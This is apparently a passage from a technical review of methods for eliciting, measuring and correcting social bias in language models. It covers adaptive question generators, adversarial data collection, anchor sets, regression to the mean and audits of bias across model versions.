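Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, let questions evolve in this way. One of them comes from a company co-founder who wants an email proposing a fair split of the shares. Grok 4 suggested 40% for a male founder and an equal 33% for a female one. For each question, the target model writes three answers per group, and a judge, which is another language model, scores them together:

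$$\text{Fitness} = B\left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\left(1-\frac{A}{5}\right)\left(1-\frac{F}{2}\right)$$

$B$ is the strength of the bias from 1 to 5, $R$ is how relevant the group is to the question, and $A$ is how openly the answer acknowledges the bias, also from 1 to 5. $F$ is 1 if the bias consists of refusing to help one group and 0 otherwise. The generator keeps questions that score above 1.8, writes more on topics that worked, and spends part of its budget on new topics.

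A question that reveals a moderate bias ($B=3$) the model doesn't acknowledge scores 1.92 and survives, if the group is irrelevant and there is no refusal, whereas one that reveals the strongest possible bias ($B=5$) with some acknowledgment ($A=3$) scores 1.6 and is dropped. This search therefore also favours biases that the model doesn't mention. It doesn't apply an equivalent of McNemar's test to each question either, and with only three answers per group, a question can survive partly by chance.

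Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepBias*, go further and train the generator itself. Their targets are models that take both an image and a question. A typical test shows a person and asks whether they have difficulty learning new technology. The image gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is always some version of "cannot determine". The search then works as follows:

1. A generator based on the language model Qwen3-32B writes 2,000 questions, each with descriptions of two or three people who differ in age, race or gender. An image model draws the people.
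2. The target model answers each question for every image. The question counts as a success for the generator if the target commits to "yes" or "no" for at least one of them.
3. Training makes the generator more likely to write questions like its successes and less likely to write ones like its failures. It then writes 2,000 new questions, and the training repeats once.
4. A second copy of Qwen3-32B rewrites each question three times. It reads the target's earlier answers and picks from a list of strategies, such as adding a realistic situation or a comparison with other people.

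The training in step 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ a successful question, $y^-$ a failed one, $\pi_\theta$ the generator in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference copy. The function $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the update. The loss falls when the generator's probability for the successful question rises relative to its probability for the failed one.

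The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions about age at different points in the search. The last column shows the results when the researchers skipped the training and rewrote the first batch of questions directly.

| Target model | Hand-built starting questions | First 2,000 questions | After training the generator | After three rewrites | Rewrites without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
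| InternVL3-8B | 92.2 | 91.4 | 83.1 | 46.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 51.3 | 79.4 |

Writing more questions had little effect. Training the generator lowered the scores by 8 or 9 points, and rewriting the questions then lowered them by another 31 to 40 points. The training also made the rewriting more effective, as the last column shows.

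But the scores don't show that the models treat young and old people differently. A model that answered "no" for every person in every image would score 0%, even though it treats them all alike and never endorses the stereotype. The images could be used to compare groups, but Li and colleagues score each image separately.

The rewrites also change the question's meaning. After three rewrites, the technology question was whether a volunteer at a class would expect the person to need more help than the others. A "yes" to this could be a guess about the volunteer's prejudices. Human reviewers approved 95.2% of 1,500 items from the finished benchmark, but the benchmark mixes these late rewrites with simpler questions from earlier stages.

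There is also little sign that the search finds weaknesses specific to the model it targets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B each did worse on the questions written against the other model than on those written against themselves. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 31.1% compared with 40.8%, and InternVL3-8B scored 39.3% compared with 46.0%. The questions seem to be hard for small models in general. Larger models scored higher, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 91% on the finished benchmark.

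### Rerunning the search on a newer version

DeepBias updates its generator but never corrects the target model. The closest it comes to testing successive versions is running the old questions on InternVL3.5-8B, the successor to InternVL3-8B. Before the rewrites, the newer model did slightly better than the older one (85.9% against 83.1%), but after them it did much worse (29.2% against 46.0%). The update may have made the model more prejudiced, or just more willing to commit to an answer. Li and colleagues also ran their two agents against the newer version, but only together with four other models, and a question counted as a success only if at least three of the five committed to "yes" or "no". They did not run a search against the newer version alone, which would have shown whether it had weaknesses of its own. One run against a single target uses about 176 hours of graphics-card time,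 so repeating it for every update would take a lot of computation.

Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their full search on two related models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two share a base model but differ in their later training, so neither is an update of the other. In loan decisions, each model showed three effects, and both favoured minority applicants. Only QwQ-32B favoured women, and only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct favoured a formal tone. A single run on each model can't show whether training caused these differences, because changing the random seed was enough to make some biases appear or disappear in Gemma 3 12B.

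### Attributes that no model proposes

All of these methods can find a bias only if something suggests the right test for it. o3 is instructed to consider what might influence a "malicious or biased human", which steers it towards familiar human prejudices. It would be less likely to propose testing for the preference that Xu and colleagues found, for résumés that the screening model wrote itself, because that isn't a human prejudice. The 30 sample applications narrow the search further, since a rare attribute may not appear in them. The pipeline also tests one attribute at a time, so separate tests of age and gender could largely miss a bias against older women.

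A partial remedy is to generate the attributes with the target model. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, give a model a scene, such as a person who often appears in a hospital, and collect the demographic words it ranks as most likely to fit. They then expand this list and build prompts that differ only in those words. This can reveal associations the researchers hadn't thought of, although the templates still determine in advance which kind of bias is tested.

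Test generation can also rely more on fixed rules and less on open-ended model output. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and Biswas (2025) apply fixed transformations to questions about seven protected groups and look for inconsistent or unfair answers. They report finding up to 14% more hidden biases than existing tools. The rules make coverage predictable but limit it to the groups in the original questions.

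The generator and the judge can also share blind spots, often with the target as well. Arcuschin and colleagues used OpenAI models to propose the attributes, write the pairs, check them and read the answers, and one of their targets was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B both to write and to rewrite questions, some of them for another Qwen model. Staab and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as both generator and judge. Models from one developer may have similar training data and so treat the same patterns as normal. If the generator treats a pattern as normal, it won't write a test for it, and if the judge does too, it will pass a biased answer as reasonable.

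One question from Staab and colleagues shows how this could happen. A parent says a teacher asked them to repeat themselves at a meeting, and wants a script for next time. When the parent was White, Qwen3-235B wrote a script in which the parent offered to rephrase or slow down. When the parent was Hispanic, the script had them mention being a Spanish speaker and ask for an interpreter, although they had said nothing about speaking Spanish. GPT-5-mini classified this as bias, but a judge that made the same assumption as Qwen3-235B might have classified it as helpful.

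Staab and colleagues checked for this risk by having Claude Sonnet 4 rescore the answers to the questions about sex, and found only small differences, in both directions. They also compared the judge's scores with those of 47 people and found a good correlation. But both checks used questions that GPT-5-mini had written and that had passed its own scoring, so they couldn't show whether it had failed to write useful questions or had discarded them. People can add their own attributes to the pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues, but that only helps with biases they already suspect.

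## How to compare bias between model versions

A fooling rate depends on the people writing the examples as well as the model, so a fair comparison requires testing both versions on the same examples. It also has to account for how those examples were chosen.

### Error rates from different rounds

*Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes the four rounds of Dynabench's hate-speech task, in which trained annotators wrote statements to trick a classifier that labels text as hateful or not. They tricked the first target model with 54.7% of their entries, and the next three with 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%. The models appear to improve a lot between the first two rounds and hardly at all between the last two.

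As with ANLI, the conditions changed between rounds, so even a rate that fell for 20 rounds wouldn't measure the model alone. In round two, annotators had hints about how to trick the model. In rounds three and four, they based their entries on real hateful content from the internet, and they were also getting better with practice.

The researchers also ran every target model on the test from every round. The table shows the macro F1, a score out of 100 that counts hateful and harmless text equally.

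| | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Target in round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Target in round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Target in round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Scores in the same column are for the same examples. Annotators tricked the second target far less often than the first, but it scored no better on the tests from rounds three and four. It had mostly learned to handle round one's examples. The third target gained about 14 points on both later tests, although the rate at which annotators tricked the target fell by only 6.5 points when it replaced the second.

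Even in a crossed comparison, a model can gain an unfair advantage if its training data includes other work by the annotators who wrote the test entries. After round two, the researchers found that scores dropped substantially on entries by annotators who weren't in the training data. They used tests written by such annotators for all the results above.

### Failures that a retrained copy gets right

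A column can still be misleading if one of the models in it was the target. A model starts training from random values and sees its examples in random order, so two copies trained on the same data will disagree on some borderline examples. If a developer keeps only the examples that version 1 failed, it will have failed some of them by chance, and another copy will get many of those right without any correction.

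This is regression to the mean. When somebody selects cases for an extreme result, the next measurement tends to be less extreme. To see how large the effect can be, let $q$ be the probability that a freshly trained copy fails a given example. Among the examples that version 1 failed, another copy's expected failure rate is

$$P(\text{copy fails} \mid \text{version 1 failed}) = \frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}$$

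where $E$ is the average over all the examples the writers tried. Suppose that every copy fails 10% of the examples, another 20% are coin tosses, and every copy passes the rest. Then $E[q] = 0.2$ and $E[q^2] = 0.15$, so the copy fails 75% of the kept examples. Version 1 failed all of them, so the error rate has dropped by 25 points and nobody has corrected anything.

*Beat the AI* (2020) measured this effect in question answering. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, each meant to fool one of three models, and the researchers kept only the questions that the targeted model got wrong. They then trained ten new copies of each model on the original data, changing only the random seed. In a separate experiment, they added the questions written against each model to its training data. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered exactly right.

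| Model | Original target | New copies, same data | New copies, with the added questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, an older design | 0.0 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 34.7 |

Somebody who compared only the first and last columns would credit the correction with 14.4 points for BiDAF, when all but about three of them came from retraining. For BERT and RoBERTa, the correction did help, by roughly 25 and 19 points. (BERT's gain may be smaller, because another experiment in the paper gives 24.4 for copies with only the original data.)

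One retrained copy isn't enough to compare model versions. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods for language models, repeated the training with three seeds and scored every result on the same 175 problems. With a method based on majority votes, the first copy solved 20 problems that the original model couldn't, but lost 11 that it could. The second copy gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. A developer who trained only the first copy would have reported an improvement, although the other two solved fewer problems than the original model.

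Retraining a large language model from scratch several times is usually too expensive. A cheaper check is to repeat only the last stage of training, with ordinary examples in place of the failures. Outside auditors can't do even this with a commercial model, so they need to compare the versions on examples chosen without regard to either version's failures.

### A worked example with invented numbers

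Suppose writers create a set of examples, set A, to try to make version 1 of a model fail. The developer uses some of the failures to train version 2 and keeps the rest of the set for testing. The writers then create set B to try to make version 2 fail. Both sets include examples that the targeted version got right. The developer also has an anchor set of 1,000 examples that stay the same for every version and that nobody wrote to make any version fail. All the numbers in this example are invented.

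| Error rate | Set A | Set B | Anchor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60% | 35% | 12% |
| Version 2 | 20% | 55% | 11% |

On set A, the correction seems to have removed two-thirds of the errors. On set B, version 2 looks much worse than version 1. If the developer compares each version on its own round, 60% against 55%, hardly anything has changed.

Sets A and B are each unfair to one version, because the writers could see that version's answers and look for examples it got wrong. The anchor set favors neither version. Version 2 makes ten fewer errors on it. If it fixed 50 old errors and made 40 new ones, McNemar's test gives $\chi^2 = 10^2/90 \approx 1.1$, well below the 3.84 needed for $p < 0.05$. Ordinary examples therefore show no sign of either the large improvement or the large decline.

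But the anchor set may contain too few examples like those in set A to show whether the correction fixed that kind of failure. To find out, the developer trains another copy of version 1 with a new seed and no correction, then tests it on set A. Suppose it errs on 45%. Then 15 of the 40 points between the versions come from retraining, and the other 25 come from the correction. If the copy had erred on 22%, the correction would have accounted for only 2 points.

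Set B needs the same check, using a second copy of version 2 trained on the same corrected data. If that copy gets 37% of set B wrong, it does about as well as version 1, and the apparent decline arose because the writers targeted one particular copy. In that case, the correction most likely fixed many failures of the kind in set A and left the model's other behaviour roughly unchanged.

### Keeping an anchor set fixed

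For a résumé screener, the anchor set would be a fixed collection of counterfactual pairs, and the developer would compare the gap in acceptance rates from one version to the next. The pairs and close imitations of them have to stay out of the training data.

It is hard to guarantee that an anchor set is independent of the correction. The hate-speech researchers used something like an anchor set: HateCheck, another team's collection of 3,728 test entries based on earlier research and interviews with people at campaigning organisations. Accuracy on it rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the fourth. The results also showed a side effect in the second model, which recognised 91% of the hateful entries but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first model had. However, HateCheck wasn't fully independent of the correction. The hints that annotators received in round two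 targeted much the same weaknesses, and the researchers found that 21 entries in their own dataset, a tiny share, were nearly identical to HateCheck entries.

The wording of the questions also has to stay fixed. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converted several bias benchmarks into two formats. One asks about each person separately, as in "Should the school hire Mary?", and the other makes the model choose between Mary and James. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. On one benchmark about desirable opportunities, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0 in the separate format and 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose. A developer who switched formats between versions could therefore record a large new bias in a model that hadn't changed. The difference between the formats disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the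 answer.

No single anchor set covers every bias, either. In the same study, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.10 and the later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.34 for preferring stereotyped answers about gender on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias. On two other benchmarks for gender stereotypes, their scores differed by no more than 0.02. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, propose pairing every main test with a family of smaller ones, each built by experts to isolate one type of bias. Researchers would also have to report the results. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, already required its users to run a gender-bias test, but most papers that gave SuperGLUE scores left out the bias result.

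An anchor set also has to be large. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

### Four open model lines on the same questions

Developers often quote a bias score for a product line long after the model behind it has changed. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores carry over to newer versions. They compared three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all openly available chat models with at most 12 billion parameters. Each of the twelve models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety. The researchers asked every question in three different wordings and averaged the results.

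Scores vary a little even when nothing has changed, so Fan and colleagues estimated how much change to expect from chance alone. For each combination of model line, benchmark and prompt, they pooled the scores of all three generations into one accuracy. They then simulated 5,000 sets of results in which every generation had that accuracy and differed only by chance. The average change between neighbouring generations was 2.2 points in the simulations and 8.0 points in the real data, or 7.7 points without the steps where the model's size had changed.

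Scores fell in 19 of the 40 changes (47.5%), so a newer generation was about as likely to score worse on a given benchmark as to score better. The BBQ results show how uneven the changes were. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, so higher is better.

| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
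| Mistral | 49.7 | 56.2 | 61.3 |
| Gemma | 31.7 | 30.3 | 65.0 |

A developer who tested Qwen's second generation and assumed the third would score the same would have overstated the third's score by 22 points. The drop doesn't show that the third generation was more prejudiced, because the audit's score combines two kinds of BBQ questions. Some have an answer in the text, while for others the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can therefore lose points by reading badly or by being too cautious.

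Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 51.3 to 24.7 at the same step. Two such large drops could have a technical cause. The models could write only 64 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, and one of the three prompts asked for reasoning, with the last letter counted as the answer. A model that reasoned at length might have reached the limit before answering. Fan and colleagues didn't try to separate the possible causes.

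Four of the audit's five benchmarks were also in a non-standard form, and two of those used labels produced by simple rules. The simulation treated each score as independent, although all the models answered the same questions and consecutive changes shared a model. Fan and colleagues therefore present the ratio of 8.0 to 2.2 as a measure of size, not as a significance test. They saved only the totals, so nobody can count the answers that flipped, which McNemar's test requires. The results support repeating the test on each new release, at least for small open models, but they don't show how big the changes would be in larger or commercial models.

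### Rebounds between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5

Comparing only two versions can hide a reversal. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) compared five generations of OpenAI's models on a task with no right answer. They asked each model to brainstorm "20 diverse user profiles" and repeated the request until they had 10,000 profiles. Each profile included a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education level, occupation and main interest.

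If a model assigns occupations without regard to gender, the two will be statistically independent across the profiles. Cao and colleagues measured how far each pair of attributes departs from this with Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(k-1,\, r-1)}}$$

$n$ is the number of profiles, $k$ and $r$ are the numbers of categories in the two attributes, and $\chi^2$ measures the difference between the actual counts and those expected if the attributes were independent. $V$ ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible association). Values for pairs with different numbers of categories aren't directly comparable, so the results were rescaled to make anything above 1 count as very high. The table shows the average over all 16 pairs and the results for three of them.

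| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 pairs | 0.803 | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.838 | 0.950 |
| Ethnicity and occupation | 1.132 | 1.064 | 0.796 | 1.095 | 1.368 |
| Sexual orientation and occupation | 0.891 | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.976 | 1.160 |
| Gender and social class | 0.493 | 0.358 | 0.542 | 0.497 | 0.398 |

Average bias fell twice in a row up to GPT-4o, then rose twice and ended above where it had started. Anyone who stopped testing at GPT-4o might have expected it to fall again. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, 15 of the 16 associations became stronger, all except the one between gender and social class.

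The task resembles an anchor set because every model received the same prompt and nobody wrote it to exploit a particular version. A change in the test is therefore unlikely to explain the rebound. It is less clear that the rebound means more social bias, because Cramér's V measures any association, including one that goes against a stereotype. GPT-5 gave IT and software jobs to 22% of its lesbian characters, compared with an average of 3.7% in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. A shift like this can raise the score even if readers would welcome it.

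Model size also complicates the comparison. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, averaged 0.707, the same as GPT-4. The difference between the smallest and largest GPT-5 models is nearly as big as the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A company that moved from a large model to a small one of the next generation could measure less bias even if the flagship model had become more biased.

### Unfairness to the target's relatives

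Regression to the mean makes other models look better on a set written against version 1. But models related to version 1 may benefit less than unrelated ones, because they share more of its weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models and four existing datasets. Instead of having people write new examples, they used each model in turn to filter out the easy ones:

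1. They partly trained the model on the task and recorded how it represented each example internally.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on those representations, each with a random part of the training data.
3. They removed the test examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few examples were left to remove.

They then scored fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining data. Nearly every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when the filter used the same base model, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

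The rest of the ranking was unstable too. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI examples, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Because all the scores were then just above chance, a few examples could change the order. Stronger filters also left more examples that the original human labellers had disagreed on, so the ranking partly depended on disputed labels.

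There is less evidence for examples that people write. On the last two rounds of ANLI, most models that Phang and colleagues trained without ANLI data scored at chance, while RoBERTa, the target's base model, scored well below it. They caution that there are too few datasets of this kind for a firm conclusion. Still, the danger is real for a developer choosing between a corrected version 2 and another company's model. Version 2 probably shares a base model with version 1, so a test made of version 1's failures would favour the other company's model. Using several different models as targets would reduce this problem, but not the problem of disputed labels.

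### Fresh examples and an anchor set together

Bowman and Dahl object that an adversarial test, made of one model's failures, leaves out whatever that model already does well, even skills essential to the task. If version 2 loses one of those skills, the test won't show it. A new model can also rank first by making different errors from the model used to build the test, without making fewer, because the test lacks examples that would expose its errors. Bowman and Dahl point out that anyone could build a test entirely from the errors of any imperfect model.

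Kiela and colleagues accept that relying only on adversarial examples is risky. They recommend testing each model on all the earlier rounds and any good fixed test, and including ordinary text alongside the adversarial examples. Testing on the earlier rounds would show whether a correction has brought back an old weakness, and the fixed test would cover ordinary cases. Kiela and colleagues don't expect scores from different editions of a benchmark to be comparable, and note that machine-translation researchers have long accepted this about their yearly contests.

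Bowman and Dahl suggest a similar combination, with an ordinary benchmark for frequent testing and occasional competitions to see how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Such competitions would also work for comparing two versions of a model. If the same writers attack both versions in the same weeks, without knowing which is which, their skill and the difficulty of the material affect both fooling rates alike.

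The results for each test set still have to be kept separate. Kiela and colleagues suggest that older rounds could be given less weight than recent ones, which would allow a single overall score. In the invented example, a plain average of the three error rates is 36% for version 1 and 29% for version 2, so the correction appears to reduce error. If set B counts twice because it is newer, the averages are almost equal, at 35.5% and 35.25%.

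## What happens when the failures are used to correct the model

After a round of testing finds failures, the developer usually adds them, with the right labels, to the training data and trains the model again, often on the failures from every round so far mixed with some ordinary data. Another method is to leave the training data unchanged and modify the trained model, either by editing its weights or by adjusting its internal calculations as it runs.

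The mix of training data matters because a neural network trained only on new examples can lose what it learned earlier. It can also learn the opposite shortcut from those examples, such as treating "not" as a sign of entailment.

A résumé screener is harder to correct in this way. Its items have no right answer, so the developer has no label to add.

### Training on failures alone

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised experiment to test how training data written to fool a model affects the models trained on it. They gave crowd workers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each, with the answers highlighted in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA (another language model), or to write questions without a model. All workers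 earned $0.75 per passage, and those who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The 741 workers wrote over 150,000 questions about 10,000 passages, and the study cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, using only passages with at least one question that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the first set included all the questions that had fooled BERT, the second included the same number chosen at random from everything the BERT group had written, and the third included the same number from the group without a model. The sets covered the same passages in the same proportions, so the differences between them came from how people had written and selected the questions.

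The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set. The first column of results is for questions from *Beat the AI* that people wrote to fool RoBERTa. The second is for ordinary questions like those in the original training data. SQuAD is a standard reading test. DROP is a test with a lot of arithmetic, and its questions were also collected adversarially.

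| Training data | Written to fool RoBERTa | Like the original data | SQuAD | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only (23,100 questions) | 15.7 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 34.1 |
| Random questions from the BERT group | 21.3 | 50.6 | 65.4 | 38.1 |
| Questions written without a model | 12.8 | 51.0 | 66.4 | 24.4 |
| Original data + questions that fooled BERT | 25.2 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 43.3 |
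| Original data + random questions from the BERT group | 24.6 | 72.8 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Original data + questions written without a model | 16.1 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 40.2 |

Training on the failures helped with other adversarial questions, but on most other tests it worked less well than training on ordinary data. When BERT was trained instead of RoBERTa, the questions written without a model gave significantly better results on nine of twelve outside datasets, and the difference was more than 10 points on six of them.

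Training on the random questions gave better results than training on the failures on most of these tests, and almost as good results on the adversarial ones. A developer who keeps only the failures therefore throws away useful training data, namely the writers' unsuccessful attempts to fool the model.

Mixing in the original data brought RoBERTa's score on similar questions back up from 41.4% to 72.6% and kept the adversarial gain. But its SQuAD score was still lower than with the original data alone (58.2% compared with 61.9%), so developers can't assume that ordinary data protects skills beyond those it covers.

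A likely reason for these losses is that a set of failures is itself a skewed sample, so training on it can introduce a new dataset bias. Each set had 1,130 validation questions. In the set written without a model, 148 questions began with "when", compared with only 50 in the set that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so date questions rarely fooled it, and a model that trains on the failures sees few of them.

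### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, so their study couldn't show whether later rounds would fill such gaps. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds to find out in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make that affordable, they used only ten passages from old books, including a biography of Michael Faraday and an account of yellow fever experiments. They also reduced NLI to two labels, so a hypothesis either followed from the passage or didn't.

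The experiment had three arms, with different crowd workers in each:

- In the first, people wrote hypotheses without a model.
- In the second, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- In the third, they started with the same RoBERTa model, but after every round the researchers trained it further on everything the arm had produced so far.

Each arm produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis. The researchers kept it only if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. They then trained fresh copies of the starting model on each arm's data.

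The final test was independent of all three arms. Eight NLI researchers, including three of the authors, wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten passages without using a model, and the team removed 21 that crowd workers found unclear. People scored 93.2% on this test.

After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate, but accuracy in that arm soon levelled off while the other two kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated arm's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The best model from the updated arm scored 84.4%, which implies a score of roughly 79% for the ordinary one. The fixed arm's model scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

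Judging by the examples, the extra rounds appear to have produced more complex hypotheses. In round 20, a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a worker facing the updated model wrote that he "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". Checking the second statement requires counting relatives across the passage. Workers facing the updated model also wrote hypotheses that were longer on average and more varied in wording, with grammar that became more complex from round to round.

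Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider them the better buy for large datasets, where adding more ordinary examples helped little.

The gain was smaller when the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. ALBERT scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed arm and 85.8% with data from the updated arm. The updated arm's data reduced ALBERT's errors by about 16%, compared with 26% for RoBERTa, so some of the benefit may have been specific to the model that the workers were trying to fool.

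This experiment answers part of the objection from Kaushik and colleagues. With enough rounds, adversarial training data can improve a model on questions that were not written to fool models. Ordinary data did better in the early rounds, which fits their result from a single round, although the tasks were different.

But Wallace and colleagues' final test used the same ten passages as their training data, which had about 700 examples per passage. The sets that Kaushik and colleagues collected against BERT had about three per passage, and covering all 10,000 of their passages at the higher density would take about seven million examples. Wallace and colleagues also tried their final models on MultiNLI and HANS, which use other texts. The three arms did about equally well there, and no better than the starting model. The longer experiment therefore doesn't show that the loop helps with unfamiliar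 material.

### Cleaner data and an unchanged shortcut

Wallace and colleagues also checked their data for two known NLI biases. They used the hypothesis-only test to measure how much the hypotheses in each arm reveal about the label. They also counted how often a hypothesis followed from the passage when over 90% of its words came from that passage. In the table, the rows for the most common label and for all pairs come from the share of each label in the data.

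| Percentage | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Accuracy from always guessing the most common label | 58.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Entailment among pairs with high word overlap | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
| Entailment among all pairs | 41.5 | 43.7 | 45.4 |

Having a model in the loop made it harder to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, but updating the model after every round did not reduce this bias further. A classifier that never saw the passage beat guessing the most common label by 15 points in the updated arm and 13 points in the fixed arm. Even after 20 rounds, such a classifier could still predict the label far better than chance.

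The results for word overlap look more encouraging. In the ordinary data, pairs with high overlap were about 13 points more likely than other pairs to be entailments. The difference was 5.5 points with the fixed model and only 2 points with the updated model, so the overlap shortcut was almost useless in the updated model's data.

Yet training on that data didn't improve accuracy on HANS, the test built to expose this same shortcut. Wallace and colleagues don't give the scores, so the starting model may already have done well, leaving little room to improve. Or it may have learned the shortcut from the hundreds of thousands of older examples, and the 7,000 new ones about ten passages may have been too few to change this. The new examples may have taught it more about details in those passages, such as Faraday's relatives, than about overlap in general.

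There is good evidence that updating the target model produces harder and more varied examples, but not that it removes a known bias. Errors could fall by 26% without any change in the bias. A hypothesis-only score can't show whether the bias remains either, because it describes the training data and not the corrected model. To find out whether the corrected model still uses the "not" shortcut, a developer has to test it on negated sentences about new subjects, with negation equally common under every label.

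### Rounds with a chosen direction

Workers in the NLI experiment could try to fool the model however they liked. *Learning from the Worst*, a hate-speech project, gave its annotators more direction and changed their instructions after each round.

In round one, annotators used their own ideas. For round two, the researchers asked them to target 22 weaknesses of hate-speech classifiers known from earlier studies. Ten concerned hateful text, such as deliberate misspellings and insults that contain the word "love". The other twelve concerned harmless text that resembles hate, such as an insult quoted in order to condemn it, or a complaint about a black cat.

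Half of the entries from round two onwards were edited copies of other entries. Annotators changed as little as possible to turn hateful text harmless or the reverse, for example by replacing a minority group with "the local council" or negating an attack. The classifier can't label both versions correctly by relying on a word they share.

When the researchers reviewed the results of round two, they found that many annotators had reused a sentence and changed only the name of the group, partly to cover more groups and partly because the trick kept working. The researchers banned these templates. Some entries were also unrealistic, so in round three annotators had to start from real posts. In round four, each annotator studied online hate against one group. Each of these changes required someone to read the entries and decide what was missing.

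After each round, the researchers added the new entries to all the earlier data, which began with 468,928 entries from public datasets. Since a round produced only about 10,000 entries, they tried including different numbers of copies of each and kept the number that worked best on development data. They used five copies of round one, a hundred of round two and one of round three. The hundred copies of round two made up about 60% of the next model's training data.

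The researchers also trained models on single rounds, without the public datasets. The table compares them with the fourth target model, using the same F1 score out of 100 as before.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
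| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 (target in round 4) | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

On the last two tests, a model trained only on round two did about as well as one trained on everything up to round three. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the change in method in round two, which introduced the chosen weaknesses and edited copies, and that repeating the loop contributed less. There is still a practical reason to retrain on all rounds, because without the older data the scores on round one's test fell by 11 to 20 points.

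### HateCheck before and after correction

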